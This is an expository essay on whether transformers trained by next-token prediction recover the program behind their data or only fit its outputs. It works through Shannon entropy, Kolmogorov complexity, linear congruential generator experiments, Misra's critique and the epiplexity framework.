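# Whether transformers recover the program behind their data or only fit its outputs

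## What it means to recover a program from its outputs

A transformer is a neural network that predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Today's large language models are transformers, and researchers also train transformers on number sequences, arithmetic and physical trajectories. Much of this data comes from a generating program, which is a short procedure such as a recurrence, an algorithm or a law of motion. The network is trained only on the program's outputs, so the question is whether it recovers the program or only learns to imitate the outputs well where training data were plentiful.

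People often mean different things when they say a network "has found the program". They may mean that it gives the right answer on every input, that it carries out the program internally, or that it writes the program down as code. A network can do one of these without the others, and a generator with only sixteen possible values is enough to show this.

### How a transformer learns to predict

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) lays out the whole transformer design in about fifty lines of pseudocode. The input is a sequence of tokens, which may be pieces of words, digits or whole numbers. The network turns each token into a vector and adds a second vector that marks its position. An attention head then computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for that token and every earlier one. The better a token's key matches the query,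 the more its value contributes to the vector at the current position. A layer usually runs several attention heads side by side, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position by itself. After a stack of such layers, the network converts the last vector into a probability for every possible next token. The numbers in all the network's matrices are its weights, or parameters.

Training sets a transformer's weights using sequences that Phuong and Hutter assume are drawn independently from some probability distribution, the training distribution. At each position the network assigns a probability to the token that came next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over positions. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, using the update θ ← θ − η∇loss(θ), where θ is the weights and η is the step size. The update depends only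 on how probable the network made the right tokens and does not refer to a program.

The loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If the network gave the right token a probability of 1/16, the loss is 4 bits. At a probability of 1/2 it is 1 bit, and at 1 it is zero. The average over the data is the cross-entropy loss, which is also nearly the number of bits per token the data would take up if the network were used to compress it. Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a lossless compressor, with an overhead of at most 2 bits per encoded output (*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, 2026). Minimising the loss therefore amounts to minimising the compressed size of the data (*Language Modeling Is Compression*, 2023). That size leaves out the bits needed to describe the network itself.

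### Two ways of counting information

Shannon entropy measures the uncertainty in a probability distribution. If outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)).

A fair sixteen-sided die has an entropy of 4 bits, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. Grünwald and Vitányi (2010), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, stress that entropy can be read as a code length. If the outcomes have entropy H, the best possible code for them needs on average at least H bits and at most H + 1.

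Entropy is a property of a distribution and doesn't measure the information in any single string. Grünwald and Vitányi describe a source that emits only two messages. Its entropy is at most 1 bit, however long or complex the messages are. They also consider the set of all binary strings of length 9,999,999,999,999,999. If all of them are equally likely, encoding a string takes that many bits on average, but the string of all 1s can be described in about 55 bits.

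Kolmogorov complexity measures the single string. It is the length of the shortest program that prints x and halts:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x },

where U is a fixed universal computer and ℓ(p) is the length in bits of the program p, including any input it reads. The first n binary digits of π look random, but a fixed program can print them once it has the number n, so their complexity grows only as log n. (Ray Solomonoff, who reached the same idea independently, built from it a theory of prediction that averages over all programs that fit the data so far.)

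Two limits on K come up again and again. It depends on the choice of computer or programming language, though only up to a constant: for any two universal languages,

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C,

with the same C for every x. The reason is that a program in one language also runs in the other with a compiler placed in front of it, and the compiler has a fixed length. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, conclude that the theory is inherently asymptotic. It makes meaningful statements about how complexity grows with longer strings, and hardly any about the exact complexity of one short string.

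The other limit is that no program can compute K for every string. Suppose one could. Then a slightly longer program, of c bits, could take a number m and search for the first integer whose complexity is at least m. That program and its input would together describe the integer in about 2 log₂ m + c bits. So m could be no larger than about 2 log₂ m + c, which is false once m is large. With c = 1,000 and m = 2,000, for example, 2,000 would have to be at most about 1,022. Any working compressor gives an upper bound on K, but in general there is no way to tell how close the bound is.

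### Sixteen numbers, a table and a formula

Take the rule x → 5x + 3 mod 16: multiply by five, add three, and keep the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 1, it gives

1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6

and then returns to 1 and repeats. The rule is a linear congruential generator (LCG), one of the family x → ax + c mod m that programmers have long used to make numbers that look random.

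Every value appears exactly once per cycle. A predictor that only counts how often each number occurs will give each a probability of 1/16 and need 4 bits per symbol, just as if the numbers came from the sixteen-sided die. A predictor that uses the previous number needs 0 bits for each symbol after the first, because 8 always follows 1 and 11 always follows 8. The entropy of a symbol is 4 bits when taken alone and 0 bits given the previous symbol. If the starting value is random and the rule is known, a sequence of any length has 4 bits of entropy in total, all from the starting value.

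A model can reach zero loss by using the formula or by storing a table that lists, for each of the sixteen numbers, the number that follows it. The table takes 64 bits, 4 for each entry. Since the loss is zero either way, we can't determine from it which method the model uses.

The formula is also not obviously shorter than the table at this size. Its constants take a dozen bits or so, but the instructions to multiply, add and take a remainder also need space, and how much depends on the language. The constant C may well exceed the difference in length between the formula and the table. The formula is clearly shorter only when the modulus is larger. With m = 2³², the table has about 4.3 billion entries of 32 bits each, which is 16 GiB. The formula needs about 96 bits for its three parameters, plus the same few instructions as before, and that difference is too large for any change of language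 to close.

A trained network has to store either solution in its weights, which have limited capacity. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter by training GPT-style transformers on random bitstrings, which have no pattern to learn and can only be memorised. At that rate, the table for m = 2³² would fill a network of about 38 billion parameters. They also distinguish what a model retains about its particular dataset from what it has learned about the process that generated the data. In the mod-16 case, once the process is known, only a sequence's starting value is left to memorise.

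In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) made a similar comparison between a table and a formula, using division modulo a prime p. They trained small two-layer transformers on a random half of the problems and tested them on the other half. Memorising n answers as though they were random takes n log₂ V bits, where V is the number of possible tokens. For p = 113, this is about 43,000 bits. Song and Ye measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter for their networks, so storing these answers would take about 55,000 parameters. For several primes, including 113, the smallest networks that solved nearly all the problems in both halves had slightly fewer parameters than the corresponding estimate. Song and Ye take this as a sign that gradient descent can find solutions more compact than the raw data.

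The size comparison alone is weak evidence, since the margin is small and capacity estimates are rough (theirs and that of Morris and colleagues differ more than fourfold). The network's results on the held-out half are better evidence. A table of the training half contains no answers for the other half, so the network must have learned something that the table lacks.

### Programs in the weights and programs in the prompt

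If every training sequence comes from x → 5x + 3 mod 16, anything the network learns about the 5 and the 3 is stored in its weights. An experimenter can instead give each sequence its own constants a and c in place of 5 and 3. The weights then don't specify which generator produced a prompt such as 1, 8, 11, 10, so the network has to infer the constants, or something that works as well, from the numbers in the prompt.

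This is in-context learning, in which the network picks up a rule from examples in the prompt while its weights stay fixed. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, note that it can happen even with patterns absent from training, and that the mechanism is still largely unknown. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) compares it with in-weights learning. In its experiments, transformers tended to generalise by rule from information stored in the weights and by similarity to stored examples from information in the prompt, although large models pretrained on language relied more on rules when generalising from the prompt.

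When every prompt uses a new program, the model needs a general method for the whole family stored in its weights, and it has to get the particular constants from the prompt. Memorisation is still possible when the family is small. Modulo 16, there are only 240 choices of a and c (leaving out a = 0), and the tables for all of them take 15,360 bits. A modest network could store all the tables and look for the one that matches the prompt.

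The remedy is to keep some constants out of training and to make the family too large to store. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) did both in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*. At m = 2³², they tested a two-layer transformer of width 1,024 on multipliers and increments absent from its training data, and it reached 100% accuracy once the prompt held enough terms. By the usual count, such a network has roughly 25 million weights in its layers. At 3.6 bits each, those weights could hold less than a thousandth of the table for a single generator, and there are about 2⁶⁴ pairs of a and c, so the network isn't looking up answers in a complete table.

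### Predictive, mechanistic and explicit recovery

Predictive recovery means that the network's outputs match the generating program's on all valid inputs, including kinds that training left out. For x → 5x + 3 mod 16, an experimenter can try all sixteen inputs. A complete lookup table passes this test as easily as the formula, so passing doesn't show which method the network uses. But if the step from 13 to 4 never occurred in the training data, the formula still gives 4, while a table filled in from the data has a blank there. The more informative test therefore uses inputs withheld from training, preferably whole kinds of input (such as unseen constants or longer sequences) and not just a random sample. When there are too many inputs to try, successes can add up to strong evidence but not proof, while one systematic failure is enough to refute the claim.

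Much depends on which generators count as "valid". Tao and colleagues tested only on generators with the longest possible cycle. By the Hull–Dobell theorem, these are the generators where c shares no factor with m, every prime factor of m divides a − 1, and 4 divides a − 1 if it divides m. Modulo 16, 32 generators qualify, and one rule works for all of them: take the number eight places back and add 8 (mod 16). In the sequence above, 9 stands eight places after 1, 0 after 8, and 3 after 11. The rule doesn't use a or c, yet given a long enough prompt it is always right on full-cycle generators. It fails on x → 3x mod 16, which runs 1, 3, 9, 11 and returns to 1. For the wider family, the rule is therefore a shortcut, meaning a computation that gives the right outputs on the training distribution without following the general procedure.

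Mechanistic recovery means that the network's internal computation carries out the generating program or an equivalent general procedure. To establish this, researchers have to change the network's internals and see how its outputs change. For example, two networks could both predict the mod-16 sequence perfectly, one by looking up answers in a stored table and the other by computing 5x + 3. Damaging one table entry in the first spoils one answer, while changing the part of the second that holds the 3 shifts all sixteen answers by the same amount. Finding a trace of the right quantity inside a network is weaker evidence, because the network may not use it.

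Tao and colleagues intervened in this way on networks trained on smaller generators. In a network trained on many moduli, they identified an attention head that seemed to estimate the modulus from the largest number seen so far. When they fed the network a sequence with modulus 2,048 but replaced that head's output with its output for modulus 1,024, the network often predicted numbers below 1,024. Replacing the output of other heads did not have this effect. In a network trained only on modulus 2,048, they blocked attention to every earlier number except the one that received the most attention. The network could still copy the lowest binary digits of its answer from that number, but it could no longer predict the higher ones.

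The networks in these experiments look back a power of two places in the prompt, copy the digits that repeat at that distance and predict the rest from the simplified pattern. This method resembles the eight-places-back rule but is more elaborate, and it is not literally "multiply by a, add c". Tao and colleagues report that it works for any a, c and starting value once the modulus is fixed. The phrase "equivalent general procedure" is meant to include cases like this one, and whether a procedure is general enough to qualify has to be argued from the inputs on which it works.

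Explicit recovery means that the network writes down the generating program as runnable code or a runnable formula. This is the simplest kind of recovery to test, because we can run what the network wrote and compare the outputs. The formula need not be written the same way as the original, since x → 21x + 19 mod 16 is the same function as x → 5x + 3 mod 16. But it should be shorter than a list of all sixteen transitions, which could also be run as code. A network that writes the correct formula might still make mistakes when applying it step by step, and a network whose only tokens are the numbers 0 to 15 cannot write a formula at all, whatever it computes internally.

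Because K is uncomputable, there is no general method for certifying that a program is the shortest one that fits data of unknown origin. Experiments on recovery avoid this problem by generating the data with a program the experimenters chose, which they can then compare with the network.

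## The argument that deep learning learns outputs and not programs

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues that networks trained by prediction learn a program's outputs but never the program itself. He made this argument in a March 2026 essay for general readers, *Shannon Got AI This Far. Kolmogorov Shows Where It Stops*. Columbia's *Talks & Media* page lists a second essay from the same month, *The Wall Between Shannon and Kolmogorov*. He also discussed the idea with the investor Martin Casado in *What's Missing Between LLMs and AGI* (2026), an episode of The a16z Show.

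### From the digits of π to a claim about training

Misra begins by asking whether π is simple or complex. Someone who hears its digits one at a time can't guess the next one any better than chance, so by statistical surprise π is as complex as a sequence can be. Yet a program of a few lines generates all the digits from the series

π = 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + 1/9 − …),

so its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. Misra equates the surprise with Shannon entropy. He thinks the two measures agree reasonably well on most everyday sequences and disagree completely on π.

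The comparison is loose because, as Grünwald and Vitányi stress, entropy is a property of a source and not of any single string. π is also an awkward test case because Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length, not its running time. After N terms the series is still off by about 1/N, so ten correct decimals take billions of terms. A network that does a fixed amount of computation per digit couldn't run this program for long even if it had found it, so its failure to predict π would be weak evidence about what training can find.

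Misra calls the cross-entropy loss a direct descendant of Shannon entropy. He grants that models capture the statistics of language with astonishing precision. But in his view Shannon's measure describes outputs, while Kolmogorov's describes the process that generated them, and he concludes that deep learning "learns the outputs" and "does not learn the program."

On The a16z Show he described a language model as an enormous matrix with a row for each possible prompt. Each row holds the probability of every possible next token. The full matrix would have more rows than there are electrons in all the galaxies, so a model can only store a compressed approximation of it. This picture doesn't rule out learning programs. For a linear congruential generator with a modulus of 2³², the most compact way to store the rows is the generator's formula. The dispute is over whether a network compresses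 its data in that way.

### From Michelson and Morley to Einstein

The essay's main illustration comes from physics. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the aether, the medium in which physicists believed light travelled. They expected this motion to make light travel at slightly different speeds along the Earth's path and across it, but they found no difference. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald reconciled this result with the aether by proposing that objects shrink along their direction of motion by exactly the amount needed to cancel the expected difference. Misra sees this as preserving a framework that physicists should have given up.

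On The a16z Show, Misra said that Einstein rejected the old axioms and found a new representation of space and time, in which one short equation accounts for everything else. Misra argued that a model that looked only for correlations could have had all the evidence and still not have produced that equation. He therefore proposes training a model on physics from before 1911 or 1916 and seeing whether it arrives at relativity.

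The Michelson–Morley result belongs with special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, but the equation Misra has in mind belongs to general relativity, which came ten years later. Lorentz also developed the contraction idea into a full theory that makes the same measurable predictions as special relativity, so no loss that scores only predictions could distinguish the two. Physicists preferred Einstein's version largely because he derived from two postulates what Lorentz had to build up from separate assumptions about matter and the aether. The episode still supports Misra's point that predictive success can leave the choice of theory open, and it suggests that a preference for simpler accounts could help settle it.

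It is less clear what program a language model would recover in this case. Most of the physicists who wrote the papers of 1900 believed in the aether. Casado suggested that a model whose data mostly support one view will always repeat that view, and Misra agreed that it would treat contrary evidence as an anomaly. But if the task is to predict what physicists of 1900 would write next, repeating their view is usually correct. A model trained on measurements would have a different task, and its failure to find physical laws would be better evidence that prediction doesn't lead to them.

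Misra also links programs to causal knowledge. He said on The a16z Show that people dodge a thrown pen because their minds simulate its path, and he regards such a simulator as the program. He cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes association (what goes with what) from intervention (what happens if someone changes something) and counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise). Misra thinks deep learning learns only association. But a short program doesn't necessarily capture causes. If two switches are always in the same position, a very short program can print both positions without showing whether flipping one would move the other.

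Casado raised a possible counterexample. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had just used language models on a problem about Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. In Misra's account, the models solved the problem for one odd number after another and then got stuck, and Knuth turned their solutions into a proof. Misra credited the models with "the Shannon part" and agreed that the Kolmogorov part was Knuth's. Almost anything a model achieves can count as Shannon under this division, so the claim must be stated more exactly before anyone can test it.

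### The argument as five premises

The case can be restated as follows:

1. The loss scores only the model's outputs.
2. The loss is lowest when the model's predictions match the conditional distribution of the data, meaning the true probability of each next token given the tokens before it.
3. Many different procedures reach that minimum on the training data.
4. Nothing in gradient training selects the procedure that generated the data.
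5. So the model fails where the training data stop.

In plain next-token prediction, the loss scores only the model's outputs, as anyone with the training code can check. But developers often add weight decay, which penalizes large weights regardless of what the model outputs. Some training text also contains programs. When a source file appears next to the output it prints, the model learns to predict both, so the program is itself one of the "outputs".

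The statement about the lowest loss is a mathematical fact about the whole training distribution, but a network is trained on only a finite sample. Shannon's theory doesn't explain how to learn the distribution from that sample. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) notes that the theory solves the compression problem if the encoder and decoder are both given the source distribution, whereas a network has to learn it. To find out how close a network gets, researchers need tasks where they can calculate the exact probabilities.

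Misra and his colleagues built such tasks, and on The a16z Show he reported that transformers came within about a thousandth of a bit of the right answer. This result is in tension with his slogan, because the tasks were too large to memorise and the networks must therefore have learned some general procedure for updating probabilities.

Many procedures can fit the same data. Suppose an experimenter trains a network on x → 5x + 3 mod 16 but shows it only even values of x. The rule x → 13x + 3 mod 16 fits just as well, because the two rules differ by 8x, which is a multiple of 16 whenever x is even. For odd x, their answers always differ by 8. If arbitrary lookup tables count too, 16⁸ functions (about 4.3 billion) fit the eight training examples, one for every way of filling in the eight missing answers. The two formulas are about equally long, so even a learner that always chose the shortest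 program might choose the wrong one. An experimenter could test which functions real networks learn by training many networks from different random starting weights and comparing their answers for odd x.

Most of the disagreement is about whether gradient training selects the generating procedure. If the premise means only that nothing guarantees this, the example with even inputs proves it. Misra's slogan depends on the stronger claim that training has no tendency towards the generating program, even when the data would allow a network to find it. If that were true, networks trained on half the problems in modular division should do no better than chance on the rest. Song and Ye's networks solved nearly all of the held-out problems, so something in the training process favoured a general rule. It could have been the architecture, the starting weights, weight decay or gradient descent itself.

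Misra's later results are also mixed. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) found that a transformer could infer from examples whether a constant shift or an arbitrary one-to-one mapping had produced them. It could not do this when the experimenters relabelled the symbols at random in every sequence. Because training rewarded this inference, the success shows that a network can learn to choose between kinds of rule, but not that gradient descent tends to find the simpler rule when both fit the data.

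The claim that models fail outside their training data is the easiest part of the argument to test, because experimenters can withhold whole kinds of input. Tao and colleagues did this with pseudorandom number generators, and their transformers could predict the output of generators with unseen moduli of up to 65,536. This refutes the claim that models always fail outside their data. It doesn't prove that the transformers found the program, since a shortcut might work for the new moduli too. Failure wouldn't prove that a model lacks the program either, because a network with the right procedure may still make errors over many steps.

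### Interpolation and program synthesis

A defender of Misra's view could reply that a new modulus lies among the old ones, so the network was only filling in a gap. François Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, made a similar argument earlier. In *The limitations of deep learning*, on the Keras blog, he describes each layer of a network as a simple geometric transformation. Together the layers form one complex transformation from the input space to the target space. Chollet infers that this transformation has to be smooth and continuous, because gradient descent can only adjust it if it is differentiable.

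A smooth surface fitted through many examples usually gives good answers between them, which is called interpolation. Outside their range, the examples no longer constrain the surface. Many programs also aren't smooth functions of their ordinary inputs. In x → 5x + 3 mod 16, for example, increasing x from 2 to 3 changes the answer from 13 to 2.

Chollet contrasts interpolation with program synthesis, a search through discrete programs for one that fits the examples. If the search finds the right program, its answers are exact however far new inputs are from the examples, and a handful of examples may be enough. But the search has no gradient to follow, and the number of candidate programs grows exponentially with their length. Language models can propose candidates, but this hasn't made the search easy. *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) tested whether models could compress data by writing programs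 that produce it. The models beat earlier compression methods on some synthetic data but did very poorly on real data.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly described what a network learns as a mapping from inputs to outputs in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. Chollet also offers a reason why training would miss the program, namely the need for smoothness. But smoothness depends on how the network represents its inputs. If it places the numbers 0 to 15 evenly around a circle, adding 3 is a turn of 67.5 degrees and multiplying by 5 multiplies the angle by 5. Both operations are smooth, and together they compute 5x + 3 mod 16 exactly. So the need for smoothness doesn't prevent a network from representing this program, although training still has to find this circular arrangement.

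### The view that good prediction requires the process

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, accepts that the loss scores only outputs, but argues that to predict the next token well enough, a model has to understand what produced it. One of his examples is a detective novel that is about to reveal the culprit's name. A model that could reliably name the culprit across many new novels would have to do something equivalent to following the clues, because word frequencies wouldn't supply the name.

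Sutskever links this to compression. To keep shortening the encoding of its data, a model must use more of the regularities that the process left in it. He sees a large neural network as a kind of computer whose program is its weights, and gradient descent as a search for a program that compresses the data well. Shannon's measure provides the training signal, and Kolmogorov's describes the ideal that the search moves toward.

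Misra's contrast between learning outputs and learning programs fails most clearly when there is too much data to store, as with generators of modulus 2³². A network can't get all of those outputs right without some general procedure.

A model can have a low average loss and still fail on rare cases, because they hardly affect the average. Suppose one kind of problem appears once in a million tokens, and a model's loss on it is 20 bits above the minimum each time. The model gets that kind of problem wrong almost every time, but its average loss is only 0.00002 bits per token above the minimum. If the problem never appears in training, errors on it add nothing to the training loss.

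## What minimising prediction error settles and what it leaves open

Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity nearly agree on average for simple sources. Misra suggests they are further apart, treating the first as a measure of a program's outputs and the second as a measure of the program itself. If they were that far apart, minimising a loss that comes from Shannon's theory might not move a network towards the program. But a model that predicts exactly as the generating program would has the lowest possible loss. The loss does not determine what the model does with inputs that never occur in training.

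### Entropy and average complexity

Since entropy belongs to a distribution, a fair comparison takes the average of K over the strings that the distribution produces. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that for any computable distribution P,

0 ≤ Σ P(x)K(x) − H(P) ≤ K(P) + C.

Here K(P) is the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities, and the constant C depends only on the choice of universal computer.

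The lower bound holds because the shortest programs for the strings form a code, and no code has an average length below the entropy. For the upper bound, a description of P is enough to build a nearly optimal code, with short codewords for likely strings. A program that prints x then needs only that description, a fixed decoder and the codeword for x. The codewords average about H(P) bits, so the programs average about H(P) + K(P) bits plus a constant.

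Suppose a linear congruential generator with a modulus of 2³² starts from a random value and prints 1,000 numbers. Writing the numbers out in full takes 32,000 bits, but their entropy is only 32 bits, all from the starting value. Describing the distribution P takes about 96 bits for the three parameters, a few more for the number 1,000, and some fixed instructions. The average Kolmogorov complexity of these sequences therefore lies between 32 bits and something like 140 bits plus a constant, so by either measure they contain very little information for their length.

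The gap can be large when the distribution is complex. Grünwald and Vitányi consider a distribution that puts all its probability on one string with no short description. Its entropy is zero, while the string's complexity may exceed its length. The theorem still holds because K(P) is at least about as large as K(x). Given P, a program can recover x by checking strings in turn until it finds the one with probability 1.

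### The digits of π

Misra uses π as his example of complete disagreement between entropy and Kolmogorov complexity. A model that treats the decimal digits as uniform random draws needs log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits per digit, or about 3.32 million bits for a million digits. This is the entropy of a source that picks every digit at random. Strings from that source also have an average Kolmogorov complexity of about 3.32 bits per digit, so the two measures agree about the source. The digits of π are a very unusual string for it to produce, because a short program can generate them.

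A source that always prints π has an entropy of zero. By Grünwald and Vitányi's bound of roughly log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, the complexity of its first million digits is at most about 29 bits plus the length of a fixed program. The two measures nearly agree here too. Misra gets a disagreement between them by comparing the entropy of the random source with the complexity of a string from the π source.

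The example also misdescribes what a language model's loss measures. The digits of π appear to occur equally often, but the loss measures how well the model predicts each digit from the ones before it, not how often each digit occurs. Adam Scherlis made this point about a similar example in a comment on *Beyond Kolmogorov and Shannon* by Gietelink Oldenziel and Shai (2022). A predictor that computes the digits from a formula gives every correct digit a probability of 1, so its loss is zero. Misra's listener does no better than chance only because the listener doesn't know that the digits come from π.

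The predictor with the formula therefore has a lower loss by 3.32 bits on every digit, the widest possible margin. Training may never find such a predictor, and a network may be unable to run it, but neither problem comes from using Shannon's measure instead of Kolmogorov's.

### What the loss rewards

Let P be the true distribution of the data and Q the distribution that a model assigns to it. The model's average loss splits into two parts:

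Σ P(x) log₂ (1/Q(x)) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q).

The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)),

which is the average number of extra bits that the data take up because the model uses Q in place of P. As Fortnow (2026) notes in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, it is never negative, and it is zero only when Q and P are the same distribution. H(P) doesn't depend on the model, so training can only reduce the divergence.

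When each number is generated from the previous one by x → 5x + 3 mod 16, a uniform model has a loss of 4 bits per number, all of it divergence that using the rule would remove.

The same holds when the generator includes some randomness. Suppose the next number follows the rule nine times in ten and is otherwise one of the other fifteen numbers, chosen at random. The entropy is now about 0.86 bits per number. The uniform model's loss is still 4 bits, of which 3.14 are divergence. A model that uses the rule and the correct error rate reaches the minimum of 0.86 bits. A model that is certain of the rule has an infinite loss at the first exception. Training on outputs doesn't penalise a model for recovering the generating program, because the program, including its random choices, defines P, and a model that predicts with those probabilities always reaches the minimum.

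The ordinary loss also does not reward a model for reaching the minimum with a short program. Fortnow argues that the best explanation of the data would minimise the divergence between the true and predicted distributions plus the length of the program that computes the predictions. The ordinary loss contains only the divergence, and Fortnow treats the length as something the developer mostly fixes in advance by choosing the number of weights. If training does prefer short programs among equally good predictors, something other than the loss must cause that preference.

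### Inputs that the loss never scores

Every term in the divergence is multiplied by P(x), so an input with zero probability contributes nothing. Two models that agree wherever P is positive therefore have the same loss, even if they disagree on every other input.

Suppose a network learns to add pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 499. The rule a + b gives the right answer to all 250,000 problems. The rule (a + b) mod 1000, which keeps only the last three digits of the sum, does too, because no sum in the training data exceeds 998. Both rules therefore have zero loss, but for 700 + 600, the first gives 1300 and the second gives 300. If the two numbers can be anything from 0 to 999, the rules disagree on 499,500 of the million possible problems.

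More data of the same kind can't separate the rules, since both would fit a billion further examples from the same range. One example with a sum of 1,000 or more would separate them, but the rule (a + b) mod 10,000 would still fit, and some larger modulus will fit any finite set of examples. Similarly, Grünwald and Vitányi note in discussing the complexity of functions that, even with unlimited access to a function's values, confirming that a program computes it would mean checking infinitely many arguments.

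The loss doesn't favour a rule for being simple, though it may be true that any sensible learner would choose a + b because it is the simpler rule.

### Insufficient data and unsuccessful learners

When a network answers 700 + 600 with 300, nothing in its data contradicts the answer, so no learner could have ruled it out from the examples alone. A different failure occurs when the data determine the program but the learner doesn't find it.

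Whether the data determine a program depends on which programs are candidates. Suppose a learner knows that some rule of the form x → ax + c mod 16 produced the sequence 1, 8, 11. Then a + c = 8 and 8a + c = 11, modulo 16. Subtracting gives 7a = 3, whose only solution is a = 5, so c = 3 and the three numbers determine the rule. If the learner instead allows any function from the sixteen numbers to themselves, the same sequence determines only two of the function's sixteen values. Even within the restricted family, some data don't determine the rule, since 5x + 3 and 13x + 3 agree modulo 16 on every even x.

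When the generator is known, the loss on fresh samples helps to tell the two failures apart, because the experimenter can often calculate H(P) exactly. If the model's loss stays above H(P), the model is missing some regularity in the samples, and the cause is the learner, its size, its computing time or the amount of training data. If the loss has reached H(P) and the model still makes mistakes on a new kind of input, correcting those mistakes would not lower the loss. A learner with a stronger preference for simple rules might still have avoided them.

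Cryptography provides an extreme case in which the data are sufficient but every practical learner fails. A cryptographic pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random bits. Such generators are widely believed to exist, though nobody has proved it. A linear congruential generator isn't one. Suppose a cryptographic generator expands a new 128-bit seed into a million bits each time. After the first few hundred bits, typically only one seed fits, so a predictor with unlimited computing time could work out the rest. A model that treats the bits as random has a loss of a million bits, but the output has at most 128 bits of entropy, so nearly all of the loss is divergence.

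Fortnow proves that no efficient model can get this reward. If a model matches the generator's output at least as well as the uniform distribution does, it must be almost exactly uniform. If a model did noticeably better on the generator's strings than on truly random ones, its loss would be an efficient test for telling the two apart, which the generator's definition rules out. So its average loss must be nearly the same on both. On truly random strings, only a nearly uniform model can do about as well as the uniform distribution.

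A short program that produces data may not give a feasible way to predict them. A network could even have the program's code in its weights and, without the seed, predict no better than chance. Its poor predictions would not be evidence that it lacked the code.

### What a learner with limited computation can extract

Neither entropy nor Kolmogorov complexity measures this difficulty, because both ignore how long a computation takes. Both assign the million pseudorandom bits only a few hundred bits of information, or somewhat more if the generator's code is long. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes the classical measures a poor guide to what a network can learn. Another of the paper's examples is AlphaZero, which learned to play chess from only the rules and games against itself. The rules and the training algorithm have short descriptions,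 and by the classical measures running them adds almost no information. Yet the trained network stores megabytes of information about how to play.

Their alternative starts from a time limit T. Consider every program Q that can, within this limit, both calculate the probability of a given dataset and draw samples from its distribution. For data X, let Q* be the program that minimises

|Q| + E[log₂ (1/Q(X))],

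where |Q| is the length of the program in bits and E is the average over the possible datasets. The length of Q* is the epiplexity of the data, S_T(X). The remaining term, E[log₂ (1/Q*(X))], is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). Epiplexity counts the structure that is worth storing in a model under the time limit, and time-bounded entropy counts whatever still looks random.

A source that prints random bits has high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes the uniform distribution. A source that prints either 010101… or 101010… has little of either. Finzi and colleagues prove that, under any polynomial time limit, the output of a cryptographic generator has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and an epiplexity close to a constant. The generator's program may be short, but a predictor can't use it without finding the seed in time.

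Nobody can search through all programs, so the experiments estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler estimate adds up how far the loss at each training step exceeds the final model's loss. If the loss fell in a straight line from 4 bits to a final level of 0 over 1,000 tokens, the estimate would be 2,000 bits. This figure depends on how slowly the network learns as well as on what it finally learns, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't rigorous. Their more careful method trains a second network on samples from the first and counts the bits needed to specify those samples. The simpler estimate is typically several times larger, though the two mostly rank datasets in the same order.

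One experiment used cellular automata, in which a row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes step by step. A fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits can specify any of them. The networks saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. They quickly learned to do this for rule 15, where time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both low. They made no progress on rule 30, so the time-bounded entropy was high and the epiplexity negligible. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly during training, and the epiplexity was high. The three programs are equally short, so a program's length alone doesn't determine how much a network can learn from its outputs.

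Other experiments required the networks to do something that the generator never does. Finzi and colleagues use Sutskever's detective novel to point out that the novelist can choose the murderer first and write the clues to fit, while a reader has to work from the clues to the murderer. In their experiment, rule 30 ran for four steps on 32 cells, and the network had to predict the result with h of the starting cells hidden. The loss settled at h bits, the true uncertainty about the hidden cells. The computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if the network had to try all 2ʰ possibilities.

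In an easier task, the network received a partial table of transition probabilities between eight symbols, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols generated from the full table. To predict well, it had to use the given probabilities and estimate the missing ones from the sequence. It learned to use the given probabilities first and to estimate the missing ones later, and it reached the theoretical minimum loss. The program that generated the sequences does no estimation, so the best predictor may have to contain more than that program. Finzi and colleagues conjecture that there is no fixed limit on how much more.

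Finzi and colleagues' result for rule 54 bears most directly on mechanistic recovery. They compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that could work through the intermediate rows one at a time. With little computation available, the direct networks compressed the data better, and their epiplexity rose as they received more. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step networks compressed better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think that the direct networks had learned a growing collection of facts about moving patterns and their collisions, whereas the step-by-step networks had learned the short rule and applied it repeatedly. They inferred this from loss curves and description lengths, and did not examine the weights to confirm it. If they are right, the generating program is the best model only for a learner with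 enough computation to run it, and a longer program that never carries out the rule can be better for a learner with less.

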